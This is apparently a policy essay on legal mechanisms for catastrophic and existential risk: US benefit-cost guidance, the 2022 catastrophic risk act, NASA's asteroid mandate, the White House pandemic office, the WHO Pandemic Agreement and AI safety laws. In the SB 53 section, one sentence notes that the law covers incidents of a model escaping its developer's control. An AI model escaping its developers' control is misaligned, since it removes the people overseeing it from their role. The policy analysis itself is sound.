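Suppose a government introduces a bill to fund research on animal viruses that might infect people. The bill would trigger the requirement, so officials would have to estimate the chance that the research helps to stop a pandemic and the chance that a laboratory accident starts one, and publish both estimates before the vote. A weak law would require only this, while a stronger one might also make the minister reply to the findings during the debate.

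The closest working model is environmental impact assessment. The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969 to promote environmental protection "for present and future generations", in the words of the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. A federal agency that plans a major project with significant environmental effects must first publish a statement of those effects and of the alternatives. If it skips this step, opponents can sue and a judge can halt the project. The agency may still go ahead with a harmful project once it has done the analysis properly.

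Environmental impact statements have force largely because people who live near a proposed road hear about it, can show how it would harm them and have a reason to pay a lawyer. Few people would be in a similar position to defend a posterity statement. It would also be much harder to check, because nobody can count the pandemics that a research programme will cause in the way that a biologist can count the frogs in a marsh.

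Deciding which regulations should trigger the analysis is also difficult. American agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026), and very few can have affected the chance of a global catastrophe. Officials who had to write a long-term assessment of each one would soon be copying the same paragraph. Agencies avoid some of this repetition in environmental assessments through scoping, in which they decide early which issues deserve attention. CEQ's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)* suggests that agencies explain these choices and give each section a "budget" of pages, but an official short of pages would probably cut the discussion of a 1 in 10,000 danger first.

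Some of the most important decisions would not trigger a statement because they don't require a bill, such as a private laboratory's decision to start an experiment or a government's decision to leave such experiments unregulated. A report due on a fixed date would cover both.

Even a duty that courts enforce can fail when speed matters. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes how the administration has restricted public comment on changes to regulations, often through measures that take effect before a court can review them. A judge who later finds the process unlawful can restore a pollution limit, but that ruling would come too late if a virus had already escaped.

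### Three proposals for American agencies

Since 1981, presidents have ordered federal agencies to carry out benefit-cost analysis of major regulations. The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, a guidance document from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. In January 2021 President Biden asked OMB how its reviews of regulations could better promote several values, including the interests of future generations. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, answered with three proposals:

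1. **Guidance.** OMB would amend Circular A-4 so that agencies estimate a regulation's effect on catastrophic and existential risks in numbers, and also defend their conclusion in words.
2. **Principles.** A non-binding set of principles would cover work outside the Circular, such as research funding and the safety of nuclear weapons. Agencies would keep a register of the extreme risks in their field, and would not ignore a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.
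3. **Annual reports.** An executive order would make each relevant agency send OMB a Catastrophic and Existential Risk Plan every year. It would contain experts' estimates, the uncertainties and proposals for new regulations or laws.

The annual reports matter most, because Circular A-4 applies only after an agency has proposed a regulation. An agency that doesn't propose one on virus research never has to analyse the danger. Phillips-Robins notes that about a third of regulations carry out explicit demands from Congress and that most of the others update old rules, so a new danger could go unanalysed for a long time.

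Phillips-Robins's order has no penalty for an agency that writes a thin plan. He relies on making agencies give their reasons in public, which he thinks improves decisions and attracts attention from Congress and voters. Wales gives some reason to doubt this, since public bodies there learned to produce the documents without changing much else.

### The case against the precautionary principle

Some scholars think numbers are useless for dangers this uncertain. They prefer the precautionary principle, which says governments should act against a grave threat even when nobody can establish its probability. Phillips-Robins rejects it, partly because he thinks policymakers cannot do without probabilities, since any choice they make, including doing nothing, is a bet.

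This is a good argument, but we can infer less from a choice than he suggests. Suppose an agency that values each life at $10 million declines to spend $1 billion on preventing a disaster that would kill 100,000 people. The deaths would cost $1 trillion, so the agency is acting as if the money would reduce the chance of disaster by less than 1 in 1,000. It might believe the figure is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in a million. Officials could still publish the break-even figure and ask experts whether the true reduction is larger or smaller, which is easier to answer than a request for a precise probability.

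His other complaint is that the principle leads to bad decisions or fails to settle them. He imagines a drug that will probably save thousands of people from heart disease, with a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. A regulator who always avoids the worst case would have to ban it. Often, as with research on new pathogens, either allowing or banning something could lead to catastrophe, so the principle does not settle the choice. Limiting the principle to plausible dangers does not help much, since someone must then decide how probable a danger has to be to count as plausible, and could use the same number in a benefit-cost analysis.

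These objections are strongest against the strict version of the principle. A milder version requires a laboratory to show that an experiment is reasonably safe before starting it. This gives clear instructions, although somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable.

Phillips-Robins also admits that benefit-cost analysis can go badly wrong with extreme risks. Pandemics, wars and changes in share prices have "fat tails", meaning that extreme cases are far more common than a bell curve would predict. The largest monthly rise in American shares between 1871 and 2021, for example, was 50.3 per cent, while a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict a record of about 16 per cent. An analyst who plans for a typical pandemic will therefore overlook the few that cause most of the deaths.

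Another problem is that people could justify large public spending by making a disaster sound barely possible. Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction was $600 trillion, so removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $600 million. To address this, Phillips-Robins proposes requiring a convincing explanation as well as a number. German judges asked for much the same from the woman who feared that CERN would destroy the Earth.

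### The 2023 Circular and its withdrawal

The Biden administration revised Circular A-4 for the first time in twenty years. A footnote in the April 2023 draft encouraged analysts to consider whether a regulation involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. The draft also told agencies to cover the important effects "likely to result" from a regulation. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) welcomed the footnote in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, and asked OMB to make clear that these effects included very improbable catastrophes.

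The final version came out that November. It lowered the discount rate to 2 per cent and explained when agencies could count effects outside the United States, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. The discount rate is the percentage by which analysts reduce the value of a benefit for each year of delay. The old Circular used 3 and 7 per cent. A benefit of $1 billion in fifty years is worth $372 million today at 2 per cent, $228 million at 3 per cent and $34 million at 7 per cent.

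OMB's new Circular A-4 applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to the remaining final ones from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 31 January, eleven days after taking office, President Trump signed the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which required OMB's director to replace the new Circular, which had been in full effect for a month, with the 2003 version. In April the director, Vought (2025), used *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* to restore the 1992 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes.

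The change reached agencies' daily work that autumn. *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that tracks federal websites, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency told staff to use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent in software that estimates the value of cleaner air. Staff had to enter these rates themselves because the software still defaulted to 2 per cent. According to EDGI, experts objected that a statute requires peer review of this kind of guidance. Nearly ten months after the order, the administration had not requested any.

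An executive act can outlast the president who made it. The 2003 Circular was an executive act, and it lasted two decades under presidents of both parties. The requirement to do benefit-cost analysis has rested on executive orders since 1981. Both survived because Republicans and Democrats found them useful. In a comment for the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), Susan Dudley, who had run regulatory review under George W. Bush, urged OMB to base the revision on widely accepted practices "to safeguard its value and stability going forward". Her advice looks sound, although the new administration might have withdrawn any revision made under Biden.

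A statute would have been harder to remove. In 2025 CEQ withdrew its regulations on environmental impact statements, but agencies still have to write the statements because Congress required them in 1969. But statutes are hard to pass. Congress passed only 68 laws in 2025, so campaigners will keep turning to the executive branch, where policies can be adopted and reversed faster.

### An ordinary calculation about catastrophe

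Shulman and Thornley asked what officials would recommend if they applied the government's usual method to global catastrophes, which Shulman and Thornley define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They used Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to calculate a 17 per cent chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, or 1.85 per cent in the next decade.

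They then proposed a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expected it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To put a price on deaths avoided, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley used that figure, the lowest in the Department of Transportation's range. The calculation goes as follows:

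- With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a catastrophe that killed 5 billion would kill at least five-ninths of them. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces it to $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion.

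The package's benefit is about 1.6 times its cost. The return of the old Circular does not affect this result, because the calculation already used a discount rate of 7 per cent and counted only American lives. Roughly 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Those years alone are worth $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the government gives no weight to people not yet born.

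This is why Shulman and Thornley think governments can spend much more on catastrophes without first persuading citizens of longtermism, the view that benefiting the far future is a key moral priority. They also argue that a policy based on longtermism would reduce existential risk only slightly further, because most of the best measures would already have funding and each new one would have less risk left to remove. If safer research and wastewater monitoring would each halve a 1 per cent risk, the first adopted would remove half a percentage point and the second a quarter.

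Refuges are an exception. A bunker that helps a few survivors rebuild civilization would save hardly anyone alive today, so it fails the ordinary cost-benefit test. In this case, the two authors do want longtermists to persuade the public. If Americans became willing to pay an average of $5 a year for such projects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

### How much depends on one guess

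The estimate of 0.1 points is the weakest input, so this table varies it while keeping the cost at $400 billion. The middle columns use Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions. The last column uses the assumptions they consider more reasonable, which value a life at $11.8 million and set the discount rate at 3 per cent.

| Fall in the decade's risk (percentage points) | Benefit, cautious | Benefit per dollar, cautious | Benefit per dollar, less cautious |
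|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $65 billion | $0.16 | $0.40 |
| 0.05 | $323 billion | $0.81 | $2.00 |
| 0.1 | $646 billion | $1.60 | $4.00 |
| 0.5 | $3.2 trillion | $8.10 | $20 |

On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe in the coming decade. On the less cautious ones, 1 in 4,000 is enough. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the chance is 1 in 200. They call 1 in 1,000 "a low bar", which seems reasonable, but nobody can test it, and it depends on how large the risk is to begin with. To meet that bar, the package would have to remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk if that risk is 1.85 per cent, and more than half if it is a tenth of that.

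A single total can also hide poor spending. The itemised budget comes to about $320 billion before rounding up. About $299 billion of that goes to pandemics and only $10 billion to AI, which accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. The AI work may be worth far more than it costs, while the last few billion dollars of wastewater monitoring may not be worth spending. A government that took benefit-cost analysis seriously would test each part separately.

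A separate argument for the pandemic measures is more convincing than the main calculation because it is based on an actual event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the chance of one in any year is about 1 per cent. Reducing that chance to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost.

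The case is weaker for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and values a statistical life at roughly £2 million, so on the cautious assumptions the same reduction in risk would be worth only around $50 billion to Britain. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost, since all of them would benefit. That requires an agreement, and each country would still be tempted to let the others pay.

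The calculation also does not remove the need for persuasion. Voters would not have to care about the distant future, but somebody would still have to convince Congress, because the package is mostly spending and legislators don't have to fund it just because its benefit-cost ratio is favourable. Shulman and Thornley accept that politicians have little incentive to propose it, and want longtermists to publicise the danger. Healy and Malhotra estimated that preparing for floods and storms also saved many times what it cost, but found that it won presidents no detectable votes.

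### What Congress ordered in 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult other departments and agencies, including Defense and NASA, and to report to four committees of Congress every ten years. The first report was due by 23 December 2023. Each report must contain experts' estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise in the next decade.

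Congress also required the Secretary to add an annex to federal disaster plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that power, water and communications have failed in many places, that state governments can barely function and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. The Federal Emergency Management Agency must then test the strategy in an exercise, and the Secretary must report on the results.

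The department commissioned the first report from RAND, a research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its main finding, according to RAND's summary, is that overall risk has risen in recent years and will probably keep rising over the next decade, although the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay the same. According to Pielke, the assessment appeared at the end of October 2024, about ten months late. The Act has no penalty for lateness.

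It does not require anyone to act on the findings either. An earlier version of the bill, described in U.S. *Senate Report 117-254*, gave a committee the job of advising Congress on improvements. The final Act gives that job to the Secretary, who gains no new powers except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

The U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annex. The exercise is due within a year of the annex, and the report on the exercise is due within a year after that, so neither is due until the department writes the annex. It is unclear whether the department has written it.

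The reporting duty has outlasted a change of president, unlike the 2023 Circular. PolicyRisk's *§823 Report Required* shows it still in force in September 2026. But the next report is not due until December 2033, so the current administration has had to do almost nothing to keep the duty. A ten-year gap between reports is sensible for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI.

Congress could fix much of this by borrowing from Phillips-Robins. It could put his annual plans into the Act, set a date for the annex and require the president to answer each recommendation in writing. The president could still reject every recommendation, but legislators would have the reasons when they voted on the next budget.

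## Legal mandates for asteroids, pandemics and advanced AI

The 2022 Act on catastrophic risk requires American officials to describe dangers, while other laws require action on a particular danger. Congress has ordered NASA to look for asteroids and created a White House office for pandemics, and legislators in Europe, California and New York have placed duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI. These laws differ in who has to act and who pays, and those differences explain much of what happened after they passed.

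### The search for asteroids

The impact of an asteroid a kilometre or more across could throw up enough debris to block sunlight and change the climate worldwide. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects of that size within ten years. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits come close to Earth's. NASA reached the goal a few years late, according to *NASA's New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*.

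Congress set a harder target in December 2005. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Near-Earth Objects* (2018), calls these objects "a serious and credible threat to humankind". It gave NASA until 2020 to detect, track and catalogue 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres across. NASA also had to characterise them, which means determining physical properties that planners of a deflection mission would need to know.

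Congress authorised no extra money for the survey, according to Astronomy's *We still can’t protect Earth from potentially hazardous asteroids*. NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford to start a new search programme, and a National Research Council review found in 2010 that the federal government had still not funded the survey. According to the review, a ground-based telescope built mostly with money from other projects could complete the survey before 2034, and a space telescope working with a ground-based one could do so well before 2030.

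NASA's inspector general reported that the search budget grew from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. Part of the increase came after a meteor about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, injuring more than a thousand people. This frightening event may have helped secure funding that the statute had not.

By the 2020 deadline, astronomers had found about 35 per cent of the objects and characterised only a small fraction, according to Golovich (2023). That paper, *On the Need for a Near-Earth Object Characterization Constellation in Low-Earth Orbit*, estimates that the search would take another 40 years at the current rate. NASA thinks there are roughly 25,000 objects of this size, so astronomers had about 13,750 left to find. *PDCO Update* (Fast and Johnson, 2023) reports that they found 548 in 2020, and at that pace they would need only 25 years.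 The longer estimate is believable because surveys tend to find the easiest objects first.

### A telescope two decades in the making

The Act's requirements are hard to meet partly because telescopes on the ground work only at night and in clear weather, and many asteroids reflect little sunlight. An infrared telescope in space can detect their heat instead. A National Academies committee concluded in 2019 that this was the most effective way to meet the requirements and would take about ten years, SpaceNews reported.

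Scientists had proposed such a telescope to NASA in 2006. For more than a decade it competed for money with missions to study planets and comets, and it kept losing. This was a strange way to treat a legal obligation, since the judges chose missions for their scientific merit rather than for their contribution to the complete catalogue the Act required. NASA took the telescope out of that competition in 2019 and later named it NEO Surveyor.

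In December 2020, the month of the deadline, NASA put off deciding whether to continue developing the telescope, for budget reasons it did not explain, according to *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission* (Dreier, 2020). In 2022 the agency committed to launching it by June 2028, at a cost of about $1.2 billion. The telescope has not yet launched. On 26 October 2026, NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was ready.

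Physics Today's *NASA pushes for asteroid detection satellite* reported that NASA would not reach the goal before 2034, even with the telescope. If NEO Surveyor launches in June 2028 and takes a decade to finish the survey, NASA will meet the goal more than 17 years late.

### What the missed deadline achieved

NASA now knows the orbits of thousands of asteroids that could each destroy a city, and none of them has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years. The Act deserves some of the credit for finding them, but several searches began in 1998, seven years before it passed. One of them, the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, now works partly to help meet the Act's requirements, according to the National Academies.

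The Act's main contribution was probably its numerical target, which let anyone compare the 35 per cent achieved with the 90 per cent required, much as the Dutch can compare finished dykes with required ones. The mandate also gave the telescope's supporters a stronger argument, because they could present it as a means of obeying the law rather than just a new scientific instrument. But they still had to make that argument in budget after budget, so the mandate did not remove the need for persuasion.

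The 1998 goal did more to reduce existential risk than the 2005 Act, though it covered far fewer objects. Most of the objects covered by the Act would devastate a region if they struck but would not destroy civilization. Asteroids more than a kilometre wide strike about once in 500,000 years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. Finding 90 per cent of them, and establishing that none of those is on course to hit Earth, cuts the remaining risk to about 1 in 50,000.

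NASA's first target was also easier to meet. Only about a thousand near-Earth objects are that large, and existing telescopes could see most of them. The later target required a new telescope that nobody had agreed to fund.

### The White House pandemic office

After Covid-19, Congress wanted one office to coordinate the government's preparations for the next pandemic. In December 2022 it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, inside the Executive Office of the President. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, gives many duties to the director, who "shall" advise the president, coordinate the departments, lead a regular working group and report to two committees of Congress every two years.

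The law is much weaker on staff. The director "may" appoint up to 25 employees, but the law sets no minimum. The section also provides no funding and designates nobody to take over when the post of director is vacant.

Under President Biden the office grew to 15 employees, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, or to more than 20 experts, according to Nikki Romanik, who helped lead it. Romanik wrote in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that the Trump administration inherited six staff in January 2025 and that all of them had left by the end of June. The office also had no director. Several news outlets had reported that the biosecurity expert Gerald Parker would lead it, but Romanik says he joined the National Security Council instead. He resigned in July.

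The office stayed empty for about a year. Its second report to Congress was due on 29 June 2026, when it had no staff to write it. In early July, with a large Ebola outbreak under way in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the White House brought in Sara Brenner, a health official, to run the office and put a second specialist, Rachel Idowu, on the National Security Council. Former officials told NOTUS that both women were capable but that nobody could run such an office as "an army of one".

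A White House spokesperson replied that three councils were handling pandemic preparedness with the agencies. A president may well prefer that arrangement, and it could work, but outsiders can hardly tell whether it does. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, requested records in July because it was unclear which pandemic plans the government was using.

The vacancy may also have slowed work on engineered pandemics, the kind that matter most for existential risk. In 2025 President Trump ordered a pause on research that could make a pathogen more harmful to people, and gave officials deadlines of up to 180 days to write new rules. A year later the officials had not published the rules. A former official told NOTUS that the people responsible kept leaving.

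Brenner may have led the pandemic office only briefly. On 30 November 2026 the health secretary announced that Brenner would become acting head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). Unless she does both jobs, the office needs another director.

All this happened without a vote to repeal the law, as it had with Israel's commission for future generations. A better statute would name an acting director, require a minimum number of staff and give the office its own budget line. A president could still appoint people who did very little, but Congress would at least have an official it could summon.

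### Preparedness powers with an expiry date

An older American law has the opposite weakness. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 supports programmes with staff and supplies, but Congress gave many of its provisions an end date. The programmes include the Strategic National Stockpile of medicines and the National Disaster Medical System (Murphy, 2026, *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*). The law also strengthened the work of a federal agency that has helped 95 vaccines, drugs and other products win FDA approval or clearance (Center for Health Security, 2025).

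Congress renewed the Act in 2013 and 2019, each time adding lessons from recent emergencies. Many provisions expired in September 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). Hardly anyone opposed preparedness. Axios' *The expiring programs Congress needs to address* (2024) reported that a Senate committee had easily approved a renewal, but House Republicans and Democrats disagreed over whether to use the bill to give the FDA more power over drug shortages.

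Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorisation expires, and has extended several of the most important powers for a few months at a time in spending bills. *Twenty years of PAHPA* (Reiling, 2026) reports that many of them still depended on such extensions in March 2026. Managers can maintain a stockpile under these conditions, but they will find it harder to persuade a company to spend ten years developing a vaccine that only the government would buy.

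The expiry dates worked as intended in one respect, because Congress updated the law when it renewed it in 2013 and 2019. Congress could have kept that benefit by requiring a review every few years while leaving the powers in force. Because the powers could expire, a dispute about drug shortages was enough to put them in doubt.

The stockpile fared better than the White House office, although the office had the safer legal position because its law has no expiry date. The stockpile had goods in warehouses, suppliers with contracts and a place in each spending bill, while the office consisted of a few people whom the president could decide not to replace.

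### The Pandemic Agreement

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind any country yet. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and it will take effect only after 60 of them ratify it.

Under the annex, countries that discover a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies make from them. Poorer countries have reason to insist on firm terms, since many waited a long time for Covid-19 vaccines. Companies and their home governments worry about the cost and about rules that would slow research.

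Negotiators missed their first target, the May 2026 World Health Assembly. In September, one of the agreement's original negotiators warned against further delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November, the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Governments now aim to finish by the May 2027 assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

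Ratification will take longer still. WHO's tobacco treaty, adopted in 2003, needed only 40 ratifications and took 21 months to come into force. At that speed, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, nine years after Covid-19 began to spread. The United States, which has a large share of the world's drug industry, has left WHO and will probably not take part.

Even then, WHO will have no power to make a country close its borders or vaccinate its people, because the text rules this out. The treaty could still help in a natural pandemic by getting samples to laboratories sooner. It offers much less protection against someone who builds a virus in secret and does not intend to share samples.

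### Promises and duties for AI companies

Governments mostly regulate AI by placing requirements on companies, whereas the American asteroid and pandemic laws place them on the government itself. A company has to pay for its own safety tests, so a finance minister cannot end them by cutting a budget. Budget cuts could still weaken enforcement, because inspectors and lawyers need salaries.

The newest American arrangement on AI is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor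 by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

Three statutes impose duties that companies cannot decline:

| | Which developers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties for new models in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
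| California's SB 53 | Mainly those above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, on broadly similar terms | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

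An operation here is a single calculation, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Legislators use the total number of operations as a rough measure of how powerful a model is likely to be.

These laws come closer to existential risk than most of the older examples of embedding. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below extinction, but the incidents the law covers include a model helping someone make a biological weapon and a model escaping its developer's control, either of which could do far more harm.

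### How quickly each could start

The accord's first deadline falls three months after the signing ceremony, and no legislature has acted nearly that fast. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began more than five years later. The original proposal had no specific rules for such models, so legislators had to add them during negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared.

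California moved faster, although its governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 before signing SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor obtained changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Haste also creates problems. The six companies are scheduled to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. Without those standards, an auditor can check whether a company does what it says, but has little basis for saying that the company should do more.

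Voluntary commitments can also make a later law easier to write. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. Some missed the agreed date and faced no penalty. Still, enough of them published something for California's legislators to see what a framework looked like, and SB 53 then made publication compulsory for large developers. Legislators could hardly have required such a document in 2022, because almost nobody had written one.

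### What happens to a company that breaks its word

A company that drops out of a voluntary accord risks embarrassment, a worse relationship with the government and perhaps the loss of federal contracts. If it has misled its customers, consumer protection law may also apply. These pressures matter, but they depend on officials who care about the accord. A president who wanted a company's help with something else could overlook a missed deadline, and the next president may have no interest in the accord.

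In October 2023 President Biden ordered AI developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The reporting was compulsory because the order relied on an existing law, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can take a large developer to court for failing to follow its own framework. This makes the framework legally binding, but the company writes it and may weaken it later, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million per violation, whereas a company with $50 billion in revenue could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion.

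Unlike California's officials, the European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. It might not readily do this to a popular American product during a trade dispute, but developers still have to take the power into account before releasing a model in Europe.

### When the threshold no longer fits

Each of these statutes has to define which models it covers. The amount of computing used in training is a convenient criterion because developers can measure it before release, but a threshold based on it is likely to become outdated. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a new model below the threshold can be more dangerous than an old one above it.

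Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year (an invented figure). A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. California's law would then no longer cover a developer with no larger model. The model would only just exceed the European threshold, and would fall below it a year later.

The revenue threshold has a different flaw. A well-funded company with no product yet could train an extremely capable model and escape most of SB 53 because its revenue was below $500 million.

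The European law is easier to update. The Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and it can designate individual models below it. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but legislators must pass them. Asking a legislature to revisit a technical definition each year brings back much of the uncertainty that building policy into law is supposed to remove.

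The accord avoids this problem because companies and officials can agree at any time to cover a new kind of model, but they can just as easily agree to leave one out. A sounder arrangement would set the basic duty in a statute, let a regulator adjust the threshold, and require public reasons for any change. The regulator would have considerable power, and companies would lobby hard to influence it, but that seems less dangerous than a safety law that no longer applies to the most dangerous models.

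### Testing institutes without a statute

A regulator also needs people who can tell how dangerous a model is. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, building on a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States created a similar body inside its standards agency. Neither government passed a law to establish its institute, and both institutes have relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing.

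Informality at first helped the British institute recruit specialists and begin testing within months, and companies may share more with a scientific partner than with an inspector who can fine them. But a company can refuse access or grant it too late for the tests to affect a release. A minister can also redirect an institute without asking parliament. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on national security and competitiveness.

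British ministers said in 2024 that they would establish their institute in law, then delayed the bill. Its most useful clause would give the institute the right to test the most capable models before release. NASA's experience suggests that the law should also provide a budget for this testing, and the empty White House office suggests that it should specify who takes charge when the director leaves.

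### State laws and federal pre-emption

Congress can override (pre-empt) the California and New York statutes, and many AI companies would prefer one national rule to a different one in each state. They reasonably complain about duplicated paperwork, though the New York amendments reduced the duplication.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and told his advisers to draft federal legislation that would replace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the order by itself left the duties in both states intact.

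The effect of pre-emption would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. A federal statute with similar duties, larger fines and a right to test models would cover developers in all 50 states and be harder to undo than the accord. If Congress blocked the state laws and left only the accord, developers would go back to making promises that no court could enforce.

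## Whether law can do without public support

The main objection to the strong claim that law should replace persuasion is that laws themselves depend on persuasion. Congress could override California's AI law by passing one of its own, for example, so the law's supporters and opponents both have to persuade Congress. A law protects nobody until people have passed it, funded it and carried it out, and its opponents can end that protection by winning a vote to repeal it. Few of these steps, however, need the support of the general public.

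### Who has to be persuaded, and when

| Step | Whose support it needs | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the law | A majority of legislators, and usually a government willing to find time for the bill | Lord Bird's future generations bill never became law at Westminster |
| Funding it | Finance ministers and the legislators who vote on each budget | NASA had a legal deadline for finding asteroids but no money for a new telescope |
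| Carrying it out | Officials, and any companies the law covers | The White House pandemic office stood empty for a year |
| Enforcing it | Somebody willing to sue, and a judge who agrees | Nobody has yet used the Welsh Act to overturn a public body's decision |
| Defending it | Enough legislators to stop a repeal | Hungary's ruling party replaced the constitution and, with it, the separate commissioner |

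Voters rarely take part directly in making or carrying out laws. They matter mainly when legislators pass or defend a law, because legislators worry about the next election. Funding the law and carrying it out depend on far fewer people, such as budget officials and agency heads, most of whom voters don't know by name.

A small group can sometimes reach legislators with little staff time. Cargill and John report that the parliamentary group that supported Lord Bird's bill had the equivalent of one full-time employee for a year. It also pushed Parliament to set up a committee on risk assessment and recruited 75 parliamentarians. But joining a group requires almost nothing of a politician, and the bill failed.

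An older case in the same book shows why the officials who carry out a law matter too. In the 1770s John Howard, a county sheriff, visited nearly every county jail in England and Wales and took his evidence of mistreatment to the House of Commons. MPs passed two reform acts without pressure from a mass movement. Howard had copies sent to the jails, but on later visits he found that many jailers were ignoring the new rules.

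### How Britain got its Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 is a good test of how much public support a law needs. It began with a popular campaign and passed almost unanimously, but one of the parties that created it now wants to repeal it.

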